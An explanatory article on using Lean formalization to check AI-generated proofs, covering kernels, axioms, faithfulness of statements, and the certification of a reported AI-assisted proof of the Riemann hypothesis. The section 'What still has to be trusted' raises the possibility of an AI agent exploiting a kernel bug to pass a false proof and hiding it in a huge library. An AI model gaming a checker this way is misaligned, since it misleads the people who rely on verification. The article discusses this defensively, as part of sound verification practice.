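# Formalization as a way to make AI claims machine-checkable, in mathematics and beyond

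## What does it mean to put a claim into machine-checkable form?

Formalization is the practice of writing definitions, assumptions, claims and proofs in a language precise enough for a computer to check. It began in mathematics and computer science in the 1960s, and for most of its history a few specialists did it slowly by hand. According to *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith, 2026), a step that fills one line on paper could take a day to formalize. Language models now write much of the formal code, so formalization takes far less human work. They also produce more informal arguments than people can realistically check by reading.

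Krippendorf and colleagues observe that an AI system can generate an argument in minutes that an expert may then need days to check. In the June 2026 benchmark *First Proof Second Batch*, for example, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave four AI systems 24 hours to solve ten research problems whose solutions nobody had published. To grade the 39 solutions the systems returned, the organisers recruited 30 specialists, three for each problem, who met at Harvard and produced at least two reports on every solution. Seven of the ten problems got at least one solution that passed. The faulty solutions were hard to catch because the AI systems tended to treat routine steps in meticulous detail and rush through the hardest ones. Sometimes they cited papers that do not contain the result in question.

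In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) expects AI proofs to accumulate faster than anyone can verify them. This has already begun on a small scale. A public database of problems posed by Paul Erdős holds dozens of AI-generated proofs, including a substantial number that no expert has vouched for. In several cases, the people who submitted the proofs have said they are not qualified to do so.

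Since long before AI, mathematicians have lacked the time to verify every result they build on, so they rely on authors they know and journals they respect. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* calls this a "trust bottleneck". A machine-written proof from a stranger has no such reputation behind it. Formalization offers a way around this because, as Tao points out, once a computer has checked every step, the correctness of the proof no longer depends on who wrote it or how careful they were.

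### How a proof assistant works

People or AI systems write formal proofs in a program called a proof assistant, or interactive theorem prover, which checks them. The most widely used is Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura released in 2013. Isabelle, Rocq and Agda are alternatives.

A piece of mathematics in Lean consists of definitions that fix what each term means, a formal statement of the claim and its assumptions, and a proof. Authors usually build on existing work, such as Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics that human reviewers vet. Krippendorf and colleagues report that Mathlib contained 137,019 definitions and 289,120 theorems in September 2026.

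Lean checks a proof by treating it as a program. Every object in Lean has a type, which is the kind of thing it is. The number 3, for example, has the type of natural numbers. A statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. A proof of "if P then Q" is a function that takes any proof of P and returns a proof of Q. To check a proof, Lean confirms that the program has the right type, as compilers routinely do.

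Few people write such programs directly. Most use tactics, short commands that simplify an expression or apply a known result. As *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) explains, Lean turns the tactics into a single program, the proof term, and a component called the kernel checks that term against the rules of logic. If a bug in a tactic produces a bad proof term, the kernel rejects the term. Users therefore rely on the kernel being correct. It has a couple of thousand lines of code, according to the lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, and its developers keep it that small so that people can audit it, as *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes.

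Like any logic, Lean relies on axioms, which are statements accepted without proof. It comes with three standard axioms, which mathematicians regard as harmless. One of them makes two propositions equal whenever each implies the other. Users can add more at their own risk. An example in The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* uses a false axiom to prove that 2 = 5. Lean cannot test whether a new axiom is consistent with the rest, but the command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those it inherits from other theorems.

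The same command exposes unfinished work. An author who has stated a theorem but not proved it can write `sorry` in place of the proof, and Lean accepts the file with a warning. This helps in planning a long project, because the main results can be laid out before the details are filled in. It can also mislead, because the editor puts check marks beside a theorem whose own proof is complete even when an earlier result it relies on still contains `sorry`. Lean treats the placeholder internally as an axiom, `sorryAx`, so it appears in the command's list. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends running the command and making sure that only the three standard names appear.

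### Why an untrusted AI may look for the proof

Finding a proof may require searching through an enormous number of possible steps with no guarantee of success, while checking one only requires going through the steps of a finished proof. The check doesn't depend on where those steps came from, so a language model's lucky guess counts as much as a professor's considered argument, provided that the kernel accepts it.

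A language model proposes a tactic, Lean executes it and returns either the remaining goals or an error message, and a search procedure uses that response to decide what to try next. Wrong proposals waste only computing time. Krippendorf and colleagues conclude that physicists can essentially trust AI output in this setting if the proof compiles, leaves nothing unresolved and uses only accepted axioms, and if it proves the intended statement, which is a major condition.

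A Lean file can contain code that runs while Lean is building it, and that code can interfere with how Lean interprets a theorem or with the computer itself. The Lean Language Reference therefore puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the same category as malicious ones. For high-risk cases, it recommends a tool called Comparator. A person first writes the statement in a separate file. Comparator builds the AI's proof in a sandbox, exports the proof term, and checks it outside the sandbox with Lean's kernel, an independently developed checker, or both. It also confirms that the theorem in the AI's file matches the one in the person's file. One still has to trust Lean's logic, Comparator and its sandbox, the absence of any bug common to all the checkers, and the statement the person wrote.

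### A worked example: kinetic energy

Krippendorf and colleagues give a small example from physics in which all these pieces appear. A moving object has kinetic energy ½mv², where m is its mass and v its velocity, and the claim is that this energy is never negative. They begin by defining a particle:

```lean
structure Particle where
  mass : ℝ
  velocity : ℝ
  mass_pos : 0 < mass
```

The symbol ℝ stands for the real numbers, so the mass and the velocity are each a number. The entry `mass_pos` is of another kind: it is a proof that the mass is greater than zero. Anyone who wants to construct a `Particle` has to supply both numbers and that proof. Next comes the energy:

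```lean
noncomputable def kineticEnergy (p : Particle) : ℝ :=
  1 / 2 * p.mass * p.velocity ^ 2
```

(The word `noncomputable` marks a definition that Lean can reason about but cannot run as a program, which is common with real numbers.) The formal statement and its proof follow:

```lean
theorem kineticEnergy_nonneg (p : Particle) : 0 ≤ kineticEnergy p := by
  unfold kineticEnergy
  have hm := p.mass_pos
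  positivity
```

Everything before `:= by` is the statement that, for any particle p, the kinetic energy of p is at least zero. The proof takes three tactics. `unfold` replaces the name by its formula, so the goal becomes 0 ≤ ½ × mass × velocity². `have` takes the proof stored in p that its mass is positive and names it `hm`. `positivity` then proves that the product cannot be negative, because ½ and the mass are positive and the square of a real number cannot be negative. Lean assembles these steps into a proof term, which the kernel checks.

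The kernel has now confirmed the conclusion for every particle that fits the definition. There are infinitely many, so no number of worked examples could do the same. Without the premise about mass, the theorem would be false, since a mass of −1 and a velocity of 1 give an energy of −½.

Lean did not check that `kineticEnergy` matches what physicists mean by kinetic energy, because the name is only a label to the kernel. If the physicists had typed the fourth power of the velocity by mistake, the same three lines would have gone through, and the file would contain a checked theorem about a different quantity that was still called `kineticEnergy`. Lean also did not establish that anything in nature resembles a `Particle`. The definition leaves out charge and spin, and the formula holds only at speeds well below that of light. An engineer who applied it to protons in an accelerator would get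 the wrong energy, even though the theorem is valid.

### Validity, faithfulness and adequacy

Krippendorf and colleagues use the example to separate three questions. Does the proof establish the formal statement? Does that statement express the intended claim? Are the assumptions appropriate for the system under study? Convenient names for the three are validity, faithfulness and adequacy. The mistaken fourth power would be a failure of faithfulness, and using the formula near the speed of light a failure of adequacy. In neither case would there be anything wrong with the proof, and the proof is all that the kernel checks. (Whether a result is interesting is another matter again. Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, as the mathematician Alex Kontorovich told the Simons Foundation.)

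A reader must therefore check that the formal statement matches the original claim, which will hopefully take much less reading than checking the proof. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The statement fits on one line, but the proof fills hundreds of pages, and the Lean version that the AI company Anthropic released in September 2026 runs to 13 million lines. Someone who trusts the kernel can skip the proof and read only the statement and the definitions behind it. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes work divided this way. An AI assistant helped write the Lean code, and the engineers themselves compared the formal statements with their original results.

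Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured how much reading formalization saves for ten results that OpenAI published with Lean proofs in August 2026. The statements that a person had to read made up only 0.263 per cent of the code. They were hard to read, however, because they relied on 218 definitions written for the release rather than taken from Mathlib. Each definition needs comparing with the standard meaning of the term, and few people can do that because it requires both expertise in the field and the ability to read Lean.

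Kallel and El Louadi go further and argue that no program could do this job, even in principle. To compare a formal statement with an informal claim mechanically, a computer would first need a formal version of the informal claim, and checking whether that version was faithful would raise the same problem again. The regress stops only when a person judges that the formal text means what it should. This seems right if the aim is a guarantee like the kernel's. Automated comparison could still be useful, since an AI reader could catch a large share of the errors.

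### Every theorem is conditional on its premises

Lean only confirms that a theorem's conclusion follows from its premises, which it takes as given. These premises can be easy to miss. The kinetic-energy theorem assumes positive mass, but that condition is in the definition of `Particle` rather than in the theorem's one-line statement. The command `#print axioms` wouldn't reveal it either, because it lists axioms and this is an ordinary hypothesis. A theorem with a clean axiom report can therefore depend on any number of assumptions, and the only way to find them is to read its statement and trace the definitions it uses.

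An author who needs a physical or economic assumption can state it as a hypothesis of the theorem or declare it with Lean's `axiom` command. Krippendorf and colleagues discourage using `axiom`. A hypothesis affects only the theorems that state it, and a later author can discharge it by proving that some model satisfies it. Lean accepts a new axiom without proof, and if it contradicts another axiom, every result that depends on both becomes worthless.

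Premises can also be impossible to satisfy. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* gives the example of a theorem named `primes_are_odd`, whose premises are that p is prime and that p equals 4. No such number exists, so the conclusion that p is odd follows trivially, as would the conclusion that p is even. The kernel correctly accepts the proof. Mathematicians call such a theorem vacuous. The kinetic-energy theorem is not vacuous, since a particle with mass 1 and velocity 0 satisfies its premises, but with longer lists of premises it can be hard to tell whether anything satisfies them all. The lecture's main case study, a formalization of a paper on building every elementary function out of one operation, includes some corollaries, labeled as conditional, that depend on a condition for which the project supplies no example.

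### Translating, proving and modelling

The word "formalization" covers several kinds of work, and it helps to know which of them an AI system has done. Given the sentence "the square root of 2 is irrational", one task is to write a Lean statement with the same meaning. Another is to find a proof that the kernel accepts. The proof comes with an automatic test of success and the translation does not, which is why AI systems have improved faster at proving. (How often AI translations change the meaning is an empirical question, and researchers have measured it.)

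Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization*, reviewed 81 papers to define the term. They define formalization as turning an expression in an informal language into a well-formed expression in a formal language that is equivalent in meaning, according to some criterion E. Autoformalization is formalization done automatically by a computer. They deliberately leave E open because a formal language rarely captures everything in an English sentence, and someone has to decide which aspects matter for the task. They also distinguish E from V, a test that a computer can run but that only approximates E, so a system may pass V and still have changed the meaning.

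The definition assumes that the original claim has a meaning definite enough to preserve, as claims in pure mathematics usually do. Physics papers mix definitions, approximations and interpretation without stating them separately, and Krippendorf and colleagues find that the hardest part is often working out what exactly to formalize. Outside the sciences there may be no mathematical structure at all. For example, before anyone can state in Lean that a cap on rents reduces the supply of housing, they have to decide what counts as supply, over what period, who the landlords and builders are, and how they respond to a lower price, none of which the original sentence specifies. Making those choices means building a formal model, a set of definitions and premises meant to represent part of the world. Two competent people could build different models and validly prove opposite conclusions. The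 original wording is too loose to favour either model, so they would have to argue about adequacy, that is, which set of premises comes closer to how landlords and builders behave.

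## Why can mathematics let a computer decide whether a proof is correct?

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Instead of a conventional paper, he posted a four-page note and a Lean library of about 17 million lines, far more than anyone can read. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof. In a joint statement quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they expressed "full confidence" that it is correct. At that point no mathematician, including Alpöge, understood the whole argument.

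### The statement was already there

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function. For a complex number s with real part greater than 1, the function is the infinite sum ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and it extends in exactly one way to a differentiable function on all complex numbers except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. Riemann conjectured that every other zero has real part ½. The positions of these zeros determine how far the count of prime numbers differs from its average trend.

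Mathlib's version is one definition:

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, the statement is that for every complex number s, if zeta of s is zero and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is one half. The condition about 1 is a technicality. The zeta function has no value there, but a function in Lean has to return something for every input, so the definition excludes that point rather than rely on a placeholder.

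This formal statement comes from a project that Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. They published it before Alpöge's proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted the definition to make that proof easier. The project also uses its definitions to prove Dirichlet's theorem, which says that a sequence such as 3, 7, 11, 15, … contains infinitely many primes whenever its first term and its step have no common factor. A seriously wrong definition would probably have made that proof fail.

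A sceptical reader can confirm that `riemannZeta` is the right function without following how Mathlib constructs it. Mathlib contains proofs that the function equals the infinite sum wherever the sum converges, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only the Riemann zeta function has both properties.

### How the communities certified the proof

Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, explained on his blog, Xena, how to interpret claims that a theorem is correct because Lean checked it. His post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) poses four questions: is the formal statement the right one, does the code compile, does it prove exactly that statement, and does it exploit a flaw in Lean? Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* goes through the answers for the Riemann proof.

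The statement took little effort to check, since Alpöge had used Mathlib's definition rather than writing his own. Compiling was a bigger job, because the library consists of 175,187 modules, or files. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled all of them without an error and kept a public log of his checks. Dozens of other people also compiled the library, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Sutherland's isolated rebuild matched what others had obtained byte for byte.

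Compilation alone would not have been enough. A library can compile while proving a weaker theorem under a famous name, or while assuming the hard part as an axiom. Statement comparison, which Comparator performs, deals with the first danger. It would also catch an extra premise, since that would change the statement. Two separate comparison tools agreed that the library proves all five of its target theorems. These are the Riemann hypothesis and related statements about Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions that generalize zeta. (The result covers every Dirichlet L-function but not the wider families for which mathematicians conjecture the same thing.)

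Hidden assumptions would show up in the list of axioms. The page for Comparator on Reservoir, Lean's package index, gives a sample configuration that permits three axioms: `propext`, `Quot.sound` and `Classical.choice`. The first makes equivalent propositions equal. The second makes related objects equal once a mathematician has grouped them into classes, as when 1/2 and 2/4 become the same fraction. The third lets a mathematician pick an element from any collection that has one. Sutherland found that all five theorems rely on only these three axioms.

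The remaining danger was that code in the files might tamper with Lean itself, so the checkers worked from an export that lists every definition and proof term as plain data. Nothing in the export runs, and a program that shares no code with Lean can read it. The results below come mostly from Sutherland's log, as reported in Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* and *Гипотеза Римана* (2026).

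| Checker | Language | How it differs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel | C++ | The official checker | Accepted every module; a recheck of the full export was still running on 22 November |
| nanoda | Rust | Developed separately from the official kernel | Accepted the full export in 27 minutes 42 seconds |
| lean4lean | Lean | Developed separately from the official kernel | Accepted every module, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on computation |
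| con-leche | Lean | Comes with a proof that it is sound | Accepted the full export in 3 minutes 15 seconds |
| con-ron | Rust | A translation of con-leche | Accepted, according to the joint statement |

The communities thus signed their certificate while some of the slower checks were still running. Sutherland also tested whether the new theorem would imply other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. This is a sensible precaution, because a formal statement that was subtly too weak would probably fail to imply them. Xataka reports that he told Scientific American the chance of anything being wrong was "approximately zero".

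### What still has to be trusted

Lean's kernel has had bugs that could make it accept a false proof. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that AI agents are very good at finding them. Lean's developers published two postmortems on such bugs in August 2026 alone. Some people worry that an agent faced with a hard theorem might look for a kernel bug instead of a proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, calls this concern theoretical, since the only agents he has seen try it had been told to. Still, an exploit would be easy to hide in 17 million lines that nobody can read.

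The usual defence is to run several checkers, so that a false proof has to get past all of them. A presentation by Lean (2026) points out that any disagreement between checkers also exposes a bug. But the checkers implement the same logic and read the same export, so a flaw in either could make them all accept a false proof. If their errors were fully independent, three checkers that each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly accepting a given proof would all accept it one time in a billion. The true risk is larger, and nobody knows by how much.

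Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, took a different approach with con-leche and had Claude write the checker together with a proof about it. The proof shows that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, one can interpret everything in the collection as objects in set theory, in a way that makes the theorems true. A contradiction has no such interpretation, so con-leche can never accept a proof of one. The proof therefore addresses both programming mistakes in the checker and doubts about Lean's logic.

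The proof assumes that set theory is consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. The argument is also slightly circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. This would cause trouble only if a kernel bug had let through a false proof of con-leche's soundness, and con-leche, nanoda and the others then all accepted a false proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which seems very unlikely.

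A sound program can still give wrong results if the compiler that turns it into machine code has a bug. De Moura acknowledges this risk for con-leche. To address it, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program, con-ron, and then to prove that the translation follows the same checking procedure. To go unnoticed, a compiler bug would have to occur in both languages and have the same effect in each. Faulty hardware is less of a concern for a proof that dozens of people have rebuilt, because a random memory error on one machine is unlikely to recur on the others.

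None of these precautions helps if a definition is wrong. If `riemannZeta` were defined as some other function, every checker would use that definition and accept a proof about the wrong function. Breitner counts 36 checkers in the public collection that Lean's developers maintain, but adding more would not catch this kind of error. People can catch it only by reading the definition or by proving theorems that use it.

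### Why mathematics suits this kind of check

The Riemann hypothesis was close to an ideal case, partly because its formal statement is one line long. A number theorist who knows a little Lean can compare that line with the textbook version in a few minutes. Other famous problems are much less convenient. Buzzard mentions a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem, that rests on over 10,000 lines of definitions not yet in Mathlib.

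Buzzard's other example is the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite symmetry groups. The AI company Axiom has announced a formal proof of it. The theorem's formal statement depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Buzzard has yet to meet anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

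That is real evidence, but only against one kind of error. The theorem says that every finite simple group is on the list. If a definition accidentally described the wrong group, the right one would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and could not be proved. But if a definition were too loose and admitted groups that don't belong, the theorem would be weaker and easier to prove, and a completed proof would not reveal the error.

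Mathematics also has definitions that many people have used for a long time. Mathematicians have been deriving consequences from the definition of the zeta function since the nineteenth century, so they would notice if a formal version failed to produce them. They also agree about axioms, at least enough that hardly anyone would reject a theorem of number theory for using the three that Lean allows. The minority who object to the axiom of choice can check the printed list of axioms to see whether a proof depends on it.

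Perhaps the largest advantage is that a theorem in pure mathematics doesn't have to match anything outside mathematics. Lean can verify a derivation of the classical formula for kinetic energy, and the formula will still give the wrong answer for a fast proton. The zeta function can't fail in this way, because there is no physical zeta function for the formal one to misrepresent. Of the three questions in the previous section, the kernel checks validity, a person has only a short statement to check for faithfulness, and adequacy hardly arises.

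The Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, show where this advantage ends. OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium Prize problem about them on 8 September 2026 and formulated its results fully in Lean, as the blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported the next day. The problem is whether a flow that starts out smooth must remain smooth under the equations. This concerns only the equations, so a checked proof answers it completely. But the equations treat water as continuous, while real water consists of molecules, so an engineer would still want to know whether the equations hold in the conditions at hand.

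### Correct, and not yet understood

Alpöge wrote that he was presenting a complete argument before mastering "a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". His letter, quoted at length in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), describes how he steered the work towards a promising combination of ideas and how Claude then "far outpaced" him near the end. He still recognized the outline of the argument, which derives from a method that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov used for an analogous problem with functions in place of whole numbers. The method needs a notion of multiplicity, meaning how many times over something is zero, and this is hard to find among the integers. Claude proposed imitating it with a very long chain of constructions called theta lifts.

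Three days after the release, Alpöge added that the Lean code contains a lot of obvious junk but does compile, according to a WIRED article excerpted in Head Topics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*. He also said that his widely repeated figure of 250,000 pages was a joke. The junk doesn't affect whether the kernel accepts the proof, because a valid proof remains valid even if it contains thousands of useless lemmas.

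Mathematicians want a proof they can read because they want to reuse its ideas. Abhishek Saha, of Queen Mary University of London, told WIRED that knowing a proof exists is different from understanding it, and that understanding could lead to new conjectures and even new fields. He expected that the community could bring the proof below 10,000 readable pages and possibly below 1,000. Alpöge predicted that it would be "massively simplified, likely immediately". Michael Rubinstein, of the University of Waterloo, has released a draft to help colleagues understand the proof's methods, unwire.hk reports. A shorter proof would be much easier to learn from, though it would not make the theorem more certain.

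Anthropic had handled an earlier result on the zeta function, in August 2026, more traditionally. Claude wrote its findings up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist validate them. Anthropic reports that Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman then examined the work to understand it, while Claude and another employee produced a Lean version. With the Riemann hypothesis, the formal proof came first and the explanation had to follow.

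Fermat's Last Theorem is the opposite case. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, and specialists had understood and taught it for three decades when Anthropic released its 13-million-line formalization in September 2026. The theorem was the last one left on a well-known list of 100 formalization challenges. Buzzard, who had been formalizing a more modern proof, explains in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that Anthropic's version follows a 1995 exposition of the original argument. Few people can have doubted the theorem, so the formalization added little confidence. But it showed that AI could formalize an argument of that depth, and the cost then fell quickly.

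The first attempt took 11 days and about 6 billion tokens of model output. In a second experiment, described in *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), a thousand agents took 28.7 hours and produced a proof one seventh as long. They had a head start, with 59 intermediate results already stated and 47 lemmas carried over from the first attempt. The hardest part was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, which one agent had given less than a 1 per cent chance of completion. About 750 agents split it into 2,418 subtasks and finished it.

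Such a formalization does not also certify the papers it follows. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used AI agents to compare parts of the first version with its published sources, and found that the intermediate results often differ from those in the papers. Some cover only the special curves that the proof of Fermat's theorem needs, and others use different definitions. Asher found no mathematical error in either the formalization or the papers. But the comparison with Mathlib had certified only Fermat's Last Theorem itself, so a number theorist who wants to rely on one of the intermediate theorems has to check how it is stated in Lean.

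### Do proofs need readers?

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that nobody would ever come to believe a proof checked only by machine. In their account, colleagues read a mathematician's proof, find mistakes, simplify it, teach it and use the result in their own work, and they believe the theorem if it survives all this. The paper attacked program verification, the effort to prove formally that software meets its specification. They argued that such proofs are so long and dull that nobody reads them or passes them on, so the process that produces belief never starts.

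This has not held up as a prediction about belief. Experts accepted the Riemann proof within a day, before any of them could have read it. The social process had already reached its limits with the Kepler conjecture, which says that the familiar way of stacking oranges is the densest possible. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998. Twelve referees spent four years on it and said they were 99 per cent sure it was correct. Hales then started a project to check the proof by computer and completed it in 2014. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, was not entirely sure of a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen. He asked the Lean community to check it, and they succeeded.

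By September 2026 some mathematicians were waiting for a computer to verify their proofs before releasing them. Tristan Buckmaster, who was working with Alpöge on questions related to Navier–Stokes, released three results with Lean-verified proofs and held back a fourth because its verification had not finished. There is a little evidence that such caution helps. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45 per cent of them with some Lean code. By mid-November it had retracted three because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. Three papers with the same mistake are too few to establish a difference in error rates, but a sign error in a proof is the kind of mistake a kernel detects.

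De Millo and his co-authors were right that trust needs a community, and much of the process they described continues. People now read, attack, rewrite and reuse the kernel and the definitions in Mathlib, instead of doing this to each proof. Because one kernel checks every theorem, the same effort covers more proofs. Most people also still take someone's word for the outcome. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its Fermat proof, his own computer ran out of memory, and he declined to vouch for anything until the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. But unlike with ordinary refereeing, anyone with such a machine can repeat the test and should get the same answer.

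The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for the Riemann hypothesis, has kept something close to the 1979 standard. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. It has since moved the problem from its "unsolved" list to its "active" one, according to Head Topics' *クレイ数学研究所、リーマン予想の解決を認め進行中問題へ移行*. The required wait makes sense if the prize is meant to reward a contribution that mathematicians have absorbed, but it would add very little protection against a logical error.

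Another argument in the 1979 paper has held up better. It anticipates Kallel and El Louadi's point that the step from an informal idea to a formal statement cannot itself be formal. Loeffler and Stoll had taken that step for the Riemann hypothesis publicly, well in advance, and in a form short enough for others to judge. Often nobody has done this. Buzzard counts about 38 OpenAI papers whose accompanying Lean code does not state the main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, and the kernel can accept the code because a proof of a lesser result can still be correct.

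## How does AI translate claims into Lean, and how often does the meaning change?

Alpöge could use a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis that others had already published. Most claims have no such statement, so someone has to write one, and increasingly an AI system does it. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) found that a leading autoformalizer changed the meaning of 19.4 per cent of the statements it translated, though the rate varies a lot with the model and the material. People make the same kind of mistake. *Theory-Level Autoformalization* (Min, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that later reviewers had to correct 118 of the 371 hand-written statements in ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics. It also counts at least 58 errors among the 672 statements in PutnamBench, which draws on a university competition.

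### From a sentence to a formal statement

Suppose the claim is the extreme value theorem, which says that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. For sets of real numbers, compact means closed and bounded, like the interval from 0 to 1 with its endpoints. An autoformalization system first searches Mathlib for the concepts it needs and finds `IsCompact` and `ContinuousOn`. If a concept is missing, someone has to define it, and the new definition needs checking too. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 formal statements, 1,642 of them open problems, that Google DeepMind maintains. The statements required 251 files of definitions and lemmas that Mathlib lacked.

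A language model drafts a statement in Lean, and Lean compiles it. If a name doesn't exist or the types don't fit, Lean returns an error and the model revises the draft. Once the draft compiles, a person or another AI system compares it with the original sentence. For *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of 68 conjectures, a pipeline drafted the 18 statements that nobody had formalized before, and an author reviewed each one.

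The model starts searching for a proof only after this. It typically splits the theorem into lemmas, attempts each one, and uses Lean's error messages to repair failed attempts. If it cannot prove the statement, or proves its negation, the statement may be wrong, and the process returns to the draft. The system in *LeanMarathon* (2026) proved seven theorems from two research papers on Erdős problems in about 27,000 lines of Lean. Aristotle, a commercial system from Harmonic, failed on both papers after tens of hours.

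AI models prove far more statements when they can use Lean's feedback. On a test set of 100 statements from *Formal Conjectures*, Claude Opus 5 proved 38.6 per cent in one attempt and 68 per cent when it could run Lean and revise. GPT 5.6 Luna improved from 26.5 to 62 per cent. Lean cannot detect a mistranslation, however, because it has only the formal statement and not the original claim to compare it with.

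### Three versions of one theorem

Mohammad and Sheikh use the extreme value theorem to show what goes wrong. A faithful version looks like this, leaving out the proof:

```lean
theorem attains_max {K : Set ℝ} (compact : IsCompact K)
    (nonempty : K.Nonempty) {f : ℝ → ℝ} (cont : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

The last line says that K contains a point x such that f(y) is at most f(x) for every y in K.

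Without the premise `nonempty`, the theorem also covers the empty set, which is compact but has no point at which a function could reach its maximum. The statement still compiles, but it is false, so it can't be proved. A good prover may find the counterexample, which shows what is missing. This version is the more literal translation, because the English sentence doesn't mention non-emptiness. Mathematicians take it for granted, so a faithful translator has to add it.

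The other mistake is to swap the quantifiers, so that the last line becomes `∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x`. This means that for every y in K, there is some x in K at which the function is at least as large as it is at y. Since x may now depend on y, one can choose x = y, so the statement is true of any function on any set, continuous or not. The proof takes one line, the kernel accepts it, and the axiom report is clean. The theorem's name still suggests a substantial result. Attempting a proof therefore exposes the first mistake but makes the second look like a correct translation. A careful reader could notice that the proof never uses compactness or continuity, but the proof of a subtler weakening might use both.

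Even the version that Mohammad and Sheikh call faithful is narrower than the sentence it translates, because it covers only sets of real numbers, while the theorem holds for compact sets in general. That reading would be right for a sentence from a first calculus course but wrong for one from a topology textbook.

### Theorems about nothing

Vacuous theorems also pass every check that Lean performs. Consider the false claim that if a sequence of positive numbers keeps strictly decreasing, it gets as close to zero as you like. The sequence 2, 1½, 1⅓, 1¼, … refutes it, because its terms never fall below 1. Here is a bad translation:

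```lean
theorem gets_close_to_zero (a : ℕ → ℕ) (pos : ∀ n, 0 < a n)
    (decreasing : ∀ n, a (n + 1) < a n) :
    ∀ ε > 0, ∃ n, a n < ε
```

The second ℕ in the first line should be ℝ. As written, the terms of the sequence are natural numbers, so a sequence that starts at 5 can fall at most five times. No such sequence decreases forever, so nothing satisfies the premises and the theorem is vacuously true. With ℝ, the statement would be false, as it should be.

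One definition in *Formal Conjectures* was meant to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, but no polynomial could satisfy it. Mathlib gives every polynomial a coefficient for every power of the variable, and those above its degree are zero, which is even. Any theorem that assumed a polynomial met the definition would therefore have been vacuously true. The corrected definition covers only coefficients up to the degree.

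### Checking one AI with another

The usual low-effort way to check a translation is to use a language model. In back-translation, a model turns the Lean statement into English, and a person or a model compares the result with the original sentence. An AI judge instead compares the original sentence directly with the Lean statement.

Mohammad and Sheikh tested both on DriftBench, a set of 2,183 English claims paired with Lean statements. A program had altered many of the Lean statements, for example by dropping a premise, so the right answers were known. The table shows the percentage of altered statements that each check caught while wrongly flagging about 3 per cent of the faithful ones (2 per cent for compiling).

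| Check | All alterations | Quantifiers | Dropped premises | Types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it compile? | 11.4 | 7 | 5 | 31 |
| Can a prover prove it? | 41.2 | 46 | 62 | 18 |
| Back-translation | 58.9 | 66 | 61 | 40 |
| AI judge | 63.3 | 74 | 67 | 42 |
| Comparing consequences | 89.6 | 94 | 93 | 66 |

(The paper's abstract gives 41.2 per cent as the result for compiling, but its results table shows that the figure comes from the attempt at proof.) AI readers are clearly better than Lean alone at catching the alterations, but they missed more than a third of them.

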